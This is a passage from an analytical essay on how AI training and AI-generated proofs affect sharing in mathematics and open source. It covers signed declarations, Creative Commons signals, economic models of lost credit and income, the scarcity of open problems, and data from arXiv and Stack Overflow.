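People sign these texts when they hear about them and feel strongly, so we can't infer from 7,200 signatures whether most mathematicians agree. But at least several thousand people object strongly enough to sign, including some of the most eminent people in the field.

Opponents cannot sign against a declaration, so Gowers could register his disagreement only by writing an essay. The Codeberg vote is the exception because it counted opponents as well as supporters. About 29% of those who took a side voted against the ban, and about half of the active members did not vote.

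The counts also overlap. Peter Scholze signed the Caltech letter and the medallists' declaration and endorsed the Leiden text, so adding the totals would count him three times. Not all the signatories are mathematicians. Those on the Leiden Declaration include an engineer who runs a technology company and someone who works at a medical school.

The Leiden Declaration has recommendations on peer review, research funding, military uses and much else, so someone may have signed it because of unreliable AI proofs and have no opinion about training data. The association's pledge is narrower and asks more of people, since AI companies offer mathematicians well-paid jobs. Its thousand members may therefore be better evidence of strong feeling than several thousand signatures, although many members presumably never intended to work for such a company.

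Surveys at least put the same question to everyone. More than 65,000 developers responded to the 2024 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About two-thirds of those who answered a question on AI ethics selected missing or incorrect attribution as a concern. But the site recruits respondents mostly through its own channels, so they are also self-selected, and someone can be concerned about attribution without thinking that a company owes it. A better survey would ask a random sample of recent arXiv authors separate questions about consent, credit, payment and open models.

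### The case for free use

The demand for consent conflicts with the freedom to use a program for any purpose, which open-source programmers have defended for decades. That freedom protects small users as well as large companies. A student can build a theorem-proving tool on mathlib without asking its 772 contributors for approval. If some contributors could refuse AI training, others could refuse military research or commercial use, and a library with many such exceptions would be hard to use. Mario Carneiro made much the same argument for mathlib in 2023.

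The Leiden group itself urges mathematicians to follow the principles of open science, and it cites the FAIR principles for research data in its advice on disclosing tools. Under the FAIR principles, researchers should publish data in forms that machines can find and use automatically, which also makes the data easier to train AI on.

Permission to use someone's work does not settle what the user owes in return. Anyone may use a published theorem, for example, but by custom they credit it. Similarly, a programmer can defend everyone's right to train on her code and still think it shabby of a company to give nothing back.

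People who gave their work away freely are often dismayed to see AI companies profit from it, and their first impulse is to add restrictions or a paywall. In her 2025 essay *"Wait, not like that"*, Molly White, a software engineer and long-time Wikipedia editor, argues that this mostly hurts the readers the work was meant for. A large company can pay for access or argue in court that it needs no permission, while a student can do neither. In her view, closing off the work to protect the commons (the stock of work that everyone may use) would destroy it.

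White thinks the greater danger is that AI companies will wear out the projects they depend on. Their crawlers put load on the projects' servers, and their chatbots answer questions without sending readers to the source, so fewer people discover Wikipedia and become editors. She wants companies to credit their sources and help pay for the infrastructure. Her case against restrictions is strong, and Codeberg's experience with crawlers supports her worry about costs, but her remedy depends on companies agreeing to pay for something they can already take.

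David Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the declaration protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. He agrees that AI developers must fix missing citations. The only direct reward for years of work on a proof may be a line on a mathematician's CV. Grants, invitations and promotions come later and depend on other people citing her. But he thinks credit for human proofs will shrink even if developers do everything right, because mathematicians cite only the work they use directly.

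Suppose an AI-written paper cites a lemma by a mathematician called Ana and uses it to prove a stronger theorem. If fifty later papers use that theorem and cite only the AI-written paper, Ana still has one citation. She would also have one if a human had proved the stronger theorem, but the fifty citations would then help that mathematician's career. As AI proves more of the theorems that others build on, a growing share of citations will help nobody's career.

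The disagreement with Bachman is partly about whether credit is a value or only a custom for distributing jobs. The Leiden group lists it as a value because whoever takes credit for a result also takes responsibility for its correctness. Citations would also be useful even if nobody needed them for promotion, because they let a reader trace an idea back to where someone first explained it.

### Withholding work from AI

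Mathematicians could also publish in forms that AI companies cannot easily collect. An author might put her papers behind a login, circulate them only in print, post them as images instead of text, or host them on a site that blocks crawlers.

Each of these ways of keeping papers from AI also makes them harder for people to read. Codeberg's defences against crawlers slow down or block some legitimate users. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, cannot read an image of a page without extra software, while a modern AI model can transcribe it fairly easily. Printed papers favour people at rich universities. Before arXiv, authors mailed copies of new papers to colleagues they knew, and other mathematicians often waited until a journal published the result.

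The protection would also be weak, because a company needs only one copy and any reader could supply it. A formal library could not use most of these methods, because they would stop Lean from reading the proofs it has to check.

Authors also cannot easily withdraw what they have already shared. In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that it would supply its users' answers to OpenAI, and some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the users. Mathematicians are in a similar position with arXiv, because companies presumably already have copies of its existing papers.

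Terence Tao fears that mathematicians will start to withhold new ideas. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he also describes good open problems as a resource that AI companies are mining "in a non-renewable fashion". He was warning of lasting damage to his field, not recommending secrecy.

A milder course would be to keep a project private until it is finished and then publish it openly. This would have protected Buckmaster and Alpöge from a rumour, but it would not stop anyone from training on the finished paper. Working in private may also delay the discovery of errors. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem mostly in secret for about seven years. After he announced a proof in 1993, a referee found a gap that took him more than a year to repair, with Richard Taylor's help. Colleagues who had followed the work might have noticed the gap sooner.

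### Creative Commons and reciprocity

In June 2025 Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the CC licences, proposed CC signals, a scheme for keeping work open while still asking for something in return. Whoever looks after a large collection would attach one of four machine-readable requests to it, addressed to anyone who uses the collection for AI.

| Signal | What the AI company should do | What it might mean for mathlib |
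|---|---|---|
| Credit | Give credit in a way that suits the use | Name mathlib in the model's documentation |
| Credit and direct contribution | Also support the collection with money or in kind, according to the company's use and means | Pay for mathlib's servers or reviewers |
| Credit and ecosystem contribution | Also support the wider community that the collection comes from | Fund Lean workshops or doctoral students |
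| Credit and openness | Use the collection only in AI systems that meet a published standard of openness | Publish the model's weights and code, with details of its training data |

None of the four requests is a refusal, so the scheme cannot express the Leiden group's demand for consent. Creative Commons worried that authors would otherwise choose between letting companies take everything and closing off their work, and White has the same worry. The requests ask companies for something on behalf of a whole collection, so the author of one lemma among mathlib's 281,979 theorems would get no personal credit, although she might benefit from better-funded reviewers.

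The signals have legal force only where the law lets the collection's owner refuse the use. Elsewhere they are requests that a company can ignore, as many crawlers ignore robots.txt. Creative Commons hopes they will become a custom that companies find embarrassing to break. Its licences also relied partly on custom, because few authors who used them could have afforded to sue.

### Where pressure worked without a licence

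Open-source programmers have sometimes got more from a company than the licence required. Apple built its Safari browser, announced in 2003, on KHTML, a program for displaying web pages that volunteers in the KDE project wrote under the LGPL. Apple published its modified source code, as the licence required, but it released the changes in large batches without their history, so the volunteers could hardly merge them into their own version. They complained publicly in 2005, and that June Apple opened its code repository and bug tracker to outsiders, which the LGPL did not require.

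OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on, has a licence that requires almost nothing of users. It was receiving roughly $2,000 a year in donations in April 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from servers. Within weeks, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and others had pledged millions of dollars to a new Linux Foundation fund for neglected projects, including OpenSSL.

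Self-interest partly explains both changes. Apple gained outside developers for its browser, and the companies that paid for OpenSSL were protecting their own servers. None of these companies gave away anything their competitors lacked, whereas Amazon would have done so by publishing the private storage system behind Aurora.

OpenAI's conduct since September follows a similar pattern. After the protests it withdrew from the Mathathon, consulted an advisory group and disclosed how many problems its model had attempted. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported the pledge on 16 October, and Actu Alt Plus says OpenAI is funding a programme of the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and science. Such funding is close to what Creative Commons calls an ecosystem contribution.

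None of these steps gives mathematicians a say over training. The $5 million is about a third of what OpenAI's representatives estimated a customer would have paid for an effort like the one on Navier–Stokes.

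## Economic models of sharing and the data that test them

Economists call software and theorems nonrival goods because copying does not wear them out. A database works as well after a thousand companies have copied it, and a theorem is just as true after a model has trained on it. Copying alone therefore cannot explain how AI companies could wear out the projects they depend on, as Molly White fears. If other people's profits make authors stop sharing, the cause must be a change in the authors' reward. A programmer may earn money from users who buy support, while a mathematician mostly earns credit.

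### How an author loses income from a program that still works

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An author maintains an open-source program with 1,000 users. Each year 2% of them buy support at $500, which brings in $10,000, and maintenance costs her $6,000. A cloud provider then launches a hosted version and takes 60% of the users, who now bring their questions to the provider. Eight of the remaining 400 buy support, so she earns $4,000, $2,000 less than her costs.

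The host may also attract people who would never have installed the program themselves. If it keeps 60% of all users, her income returns to $10,000 only when total use reaches 2.5 times its original level, because 1,000 of the 2,500 users then deal with her directly. She covers her costs at 1,500 total users. In general, if a host takes a share *s* of the users, total use must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to restore her income. That factor is ten when the host takes 90%.

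These numbers hold only if the users who leave were no more likely to buy support than those who stay. But companies that pay for hosting are probably the ones that would have paid for support. If the host took 16 of the 20 buyers, the author's income would fall to $2,000, and total use would have to grow fivefold to restore it.

An AI assistant reduces her income even though people still run her program, because they ask the assistant instead of reading her documentation, where she advertises support. If 70% of her 1,000 users never open the documentation, 2% of the other 300 buy support and she earns $3,000. Total use would have to grow about 3.3 times to make up for this. Such growth is easier to imagine here, since an assistant helps people who could not have used the program alone. But it also answers questions that people used to pay her to answer, so fewer than 2% of her remaining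 readers may buy support.

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, report a real case that looks similar. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator says that documentation traffic has fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue is down close to 80%. If both figures cover the same period, revenue per visit fell by about two-thirds, so lost traffic cannot be the whole explanation. Tailwind sells ready-made page components, which an AI assistant can also write.

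Suppose that 1,000 people a year use a mathematician's lemma and 2% of them publish a paper that cites it. If 60% of the users get the lemma from an AI model that doesn't name her, her citations fall from 20 a year to eight, and use must again grow 2.5 times to restore them. But she has no maintenance bill, because a university pays her salary, and if her post is permanent she could carry on even if she lost all 20 citations.

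Hiring committees also compare candidates with one another, so if models reduced everyone's citations by the same proportion, the ranking would not change. The loss would matter most to a young mathematician whose main contribution is a handy technique that people use without asking where it came from. A rival with a famous theorem would probably still get credit for it.

### A model of open source when AI agents do the choosing

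Koren and colleagues study what happens when AI agents choose and combine open-source packages for people who may never learn which ones they are using. In their model, a developer pays to build a program before knowing how good it will be. She then decides whether to publish it, which adds the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. Most programs turn out poor and a few turn out excellent. Each user picks the package that suits him best and uses it directly or through an agent. Developers also build new programs out of existing packages, so a good supply of packages makes new programs cheaper to build.

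Agents make packages easier to use and to build on, which lowers the cost of development. But when people use a package through an agent, its developer gets no reward, because the main version of the model assumes that only direct users bring in money, reputation or job offers. If developers use agents but their users don't, more projects start and quality rises. Once users switch too, the lost reward outweighs the lower development cost.

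The table shows the formulas' results when agents handle 70% of use and the other quantities take the values that Koren and colleagues prefer.

| Quantity | Level compared with a world without agents |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of a package of given quality | 149% |
| Developer's reward per user | 30% |
| Projects started | 26% |
| Packages published | 30% |
| Average quality of published packages | 95% |
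| Total benefit to users | 64% |

Users lose overall because they have far fewer packages to choose from, even though each is easier to use. Koren and colleagues also calculate how much of their reward developers could lose before the number of new projects falls below its earlier level. At 70% agent use, they could lose only about 11%, because agents cut development costs by only about 12%. To stay within that limit, users who work through agents would have to contribute at least 84% as much as direct users do. Alternatively, 84% of developers' income would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants. The researchers suggest that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians.

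The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that the number of users stays fixed, which rules out the growth that could offset the author's losses in the worked example. If agents brought in about three times as many users, as many projects would start as before. Agents let people without programming skills build software, but nobody seems to have measured how many new users a typical package has gained this way.

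Another weakness is the assumption that attention pays for open source. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to it, mostly as their employees' time. Dawn Foster's counts show that the owners' employees wrote nearly all the code for Elasticsearch and Terraform. A company that sells a hosted service, or needs the program for its own business, has reasons to keep paying those employees even if nobody reads the documentation. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out large business software, and it fits a small project run by one or two people much better.

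The loss to users also depends on people switching between an agent and direct use more readily than between two packages. If both switches were equally easy, users would come out even, although 70% of the packages would still disappear. The researchers found no direct estimate of how readily people switch between open-source packages, so they used one from a study of video games sold between 1994 and 2002. They suggest that this understates the loss, because two software libraries are probably harder to swap than two games.

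Koren and colleagues chose their model's values to match data on adoption and project success, but they did not test its main prediction, that fewer packages would appear. Code uploads to public repositories are still rising. The researchers say this fits the early phase, in which agents help developers start many projects that nobody else uses.

The model is less alarming for mathematics than its title suggests. University salaries do not depend on how readers reach a paper, so most mathematicians already have the protection that open-source maintainers would need. The danger is greater for people who do not yet have a permanent job.

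### Why some companies give their models away

Companies also share work that rivals can profit from. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have published the weights of large models that were expensive to train. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to study why. They found that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. In their account, the owner makes up the difference later by learning from outside developers' adaptations when it builds its next model.

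That explanation is partly built into the method. Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, so any cost that short-term income doesn't cover must be matched by a long-term benefit. Companies could also take on that cost because they want publicity, because of a founder's convictions or by mistake. If Jamison and Yu are right, though, appeals for reciprocity will work best on companies that need outside help. The two cite research suggesting that companies have less incentive to publish a model as it approaches the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic can also learn from their customers' use without publishing anything.

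### The paradox of reuse

In 2015 people worried that Google was answering searches with facts from Wikipedia without linking to it. Wikipedia would then lose some of the visitors who become its volunteers and donors, as White later argued about chatbots. If enough readers stayed away, Wikipedia would decline, and so would Google's answers. Vincent and Pham call this the paradox of reuse, in which reusing a source without credit eventually harms the company that reuses it.

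Google's case had a fairly simple remedy: showing the source more prominently. Early chatbots brought the problem back because they gave no links. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, but a reader satisfied with the answer may not follow the link, so credit solves only part of the problem. A chatbot also competes with Wikipedia for people's time, whether or not it uses Wikipedia's text.

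AI clearly isn't getting worse, although the paradox seems to predict that it should be by now. Vincent and Pham attribute this to a new supply of data for the companies. A programmer with a bug would once have posted a question on a public site such as Stack Overflow. If she now fixes it with a coding agent, she leaves a detailed record of the attempts, the errors and the final repair, which may go to the AI company unless she opts out.

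Vincent and Pham call the result a "quasi-enclosure". Other programmers still benefit from her work, because it may improve a model that they can use cheaply. But the company could raise the price or withdraw the model at any time, whereas anyone who has downloaded Stack Overflow's public archive can keep it. Vincent and Pham attribute the loss of public knowledge to how companies store the data, because they think a model could be just as good if its users' records went into a public archive.

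This form of the paradox applies quite directly to mathematics. When a mathematician works out a lemma with a chatbot, the false starts may never reach a colleague or a public forum. Tristan Buckmaster's drafts in Codex were a record of this kind of work, whether or not OpenAI trained on them. Even if every finished paper still appeared on arXiv, AI companies would hold a growing share of the informal knowledge about which approaches fail.

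### Whether good open problems can run out

An open problem is used up once someone solves it, whereas code and theorems can be reused. Tao (2026) argues that good open problems could become scarce, and compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a region beside an ocean. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a digit of pi extremely far along, but most are not worth attention because they are far too easy or too hard, or because the answer would not lead to further results.

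Mathematicians used to judge a problem partly by how experts had fared on it. If experts had failed to solve it for ten years but had solved similar problems, it probably lay just beyond existing methods, and whoever solved it would probably learn something new. In a later post in the same series, Tao argues that AI has "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas, so these signals no longer work. There is also no clear boundary between the problems AI can and can't solve, partly because companies don't disclose their failures. A doctoral student choosing a problem can't tell whether a model will solve it next month. OpenAI has since disclosed how many problems it attempted for its October release, but the student would need to know which ones the model failed to solve.

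One way to test the argument is to count the problems that remain unsolved after a company tries a long list of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes two attempts by teams at Google DeepMind. The third row of the table is OpenAI's October release.

| Date | Company | Problems attempted | New solutions | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
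| May 2026 | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,000 | about 235 | about 6% |

About 94% of the problems OpenAI tried remained at least partly open. But the share solved rose roughly tenfold in nine months. The rows do not form a clean trend, because the companies used different models, budgets and problems. DeepMind worked only on Erdős problems, and in May only on those already written in formal logic. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a test made of unsolved problems, expects each new model to bring a batch of solutions, followed by a long quiet period.

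A list of open problems can also shrink without harm. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom's website listed 565 Erdős problems as solved and 652 as open. Bloom had hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". By that standard, AI has been doing what he wanted. Tao's argument depends on how many of the remaining problems are worth a mathematician's time, which no list records.

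Solutions can lead to new problems, too. Within days of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Bloom and three colleagues then disproved the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, which holds that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers is still open. These results solved more problems than they created, but they also gave mathematicians a new method, which is how earlier breakthroughs opened up new areas.

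This renewal requires someone to understand the proof. Mathematicians had studied the unit distance proof closely and improved on it within weeks, but they had understood hardly any of the October proofs when OpenAI released them. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions to ask. If he is right, releasing hundreds of proofs at once could use up problems faster than mathematicians can learn enough from the solutions to pose new ones.

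The effect on motivation is easier to see. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. But Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the website's most active contributors, still enjoys simplifying and generalising what the models produce, and more people now invite him to work with them.

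In October, Tao (2026) stressed in *Math 2.0* that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after enormous computation, and that the frontier will always expand. This is compatible with his warning, since there can be endless hard problems but too few that a person can recognise as promising and finish before an AI company does.

### When it stops paying to talk about a problem

If a promising problem is the scarce thing, telling people about it is risky, because a rumour can now start a race, as it did over Navier–Stokes. In another invented example, a mathematician has a 40% chance of solving her problem alone and a 60% chance if she discusses it with colleagues, but discussing it also creates a risk that word gets out and somebody overtakes her. She is better off talking as long as that risk is below one-third. At one-third, her chance of finishing first is two-thirds of 60%, or 40%,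 the same as if she had kept quiet. The risk was usually much lower than that when another expert needed a year to overtake her, but it is higher if a company can put thousands of agents on the problem within a day.

But silence protects her only if nobody would have tried the problem anyway. AI companies already run their models on published lists of open problems. For a famous conjecture, then, she gains little by hiding her interest and still loses her colleagues' help. Secrecy is more tempting when the question or strategy is new, but those are also the ideas other mathematicians would gain most from hearing.

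Auffinger (2026) reports in *Open problems, open mathematics* that this is already happening. Colleagues have told him they will no longer post on arXiv, and he has seen trainees post rushed papers because they feared that others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work. He now advises his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work.

These are one person's conversations over a few weeks, soon after the Navier–Stokes dispute. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the discussion on mathematicians' blogs generally positive. Another guest writer on Tao's blog, Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who no longer felt like putting in any effort because models could do everything from a prompt. If many students react like that, there will be fewer mathematicians to share anything, even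 if the rules on credit are generous.

Auffinger suggests learning from genetics. The Bermuda Principles of the 1990s required laboratories in the Human Genome Project to release DNA sequences quickly. This created a risk that others would publish the main findings before the scientists who had produced the data, so the later Fort Lauderdale Agreement gave responsibilities to the data's users and funders as well as its producers. An equivalent for mathematics might give whoever proposes a new strategy a fixed period to finish the work before others apply AI to it. Funders could enforce the rules in genetics because they paid for much of the work of both producers and users. AI companies don't depend on such grants, so they would have to accept the rule voluntarily.

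### Signs of withdrawal

Public data can show whether people have started sharing less, although the measures cover different kinds of behaviour. Website owners have certainly become more restrictive. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who study AI training data, audited 14,000 websites in 2024 and found that within a year site owners had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training collection, and about 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. They did this mainly with instructions to crawlers in robots.txt files. People can still read most of these sites, and publishers with something to sell have the strongest reason to block AI companies, so the audit is weak evidence of what unpaid authors will do.

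Activity on Stack Overflow has fallen much further. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months. The researchers compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT had affected less, including mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. This is the best evidence available that AI caused some of the decline. Vincent and Pham add that new questions fell by about 78% in the year to late 2025. That figure has no comparison group, and the site had other problems, so we can't attribute the whole drop to AI.

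The part of Stack Overflow's decline that AI caused came mostly from people getting faster answers from chatbots, not from protest. Many of the missing questions would have repeated old ones, but the public still loses the new answers. The decline supports the paradox of reuse, but it is weak evidence of whether authors resent AI companies enough to stop sharing. Wikipedia's 8% fall in human page views is even weaker evidence, because it measures reading, not editing.

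Submissions to arXiv, by contrast, have risen. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so they roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap, but submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

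Boboris writes that AI tools are helping to drive the increase in papers by making parts of research faster and easier. Trainees who rush out papers for fear of being overtaken also add to the count. More papers therefore need not mean that more people are willing to share, or that they are sharing their best ideas. The total also covers physics, computer science and other fields, whose growth could hide a decline in mathematics. Avasthi (2026) notes, for example, that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years.

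arXiv's monthly total is also too large to reveal a boycott. Suppose a thousand mathematicians, about as many as have joined the Association for Human Mathematics, each posted three fewer papers a year. arXiv would lose about 250 papers a month, or 0.6% of October's total, while submissions rose by more than 4% between September and October. The effect would be even smaller if the mathematicians withheld only their unfinished ideas or delayed their papers by six months.

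A better test would follow individuals, as Foster did with the outside contributors to Redis. Someone could list the mathematicians who posted papers regularly before September 2026 and check a year later how many still do, and how long they wait to post a paper after announcing its result in a talk. Comparing younger authors with professors in permanent posts would also show whether the people with the most to lose are withdrawing first.
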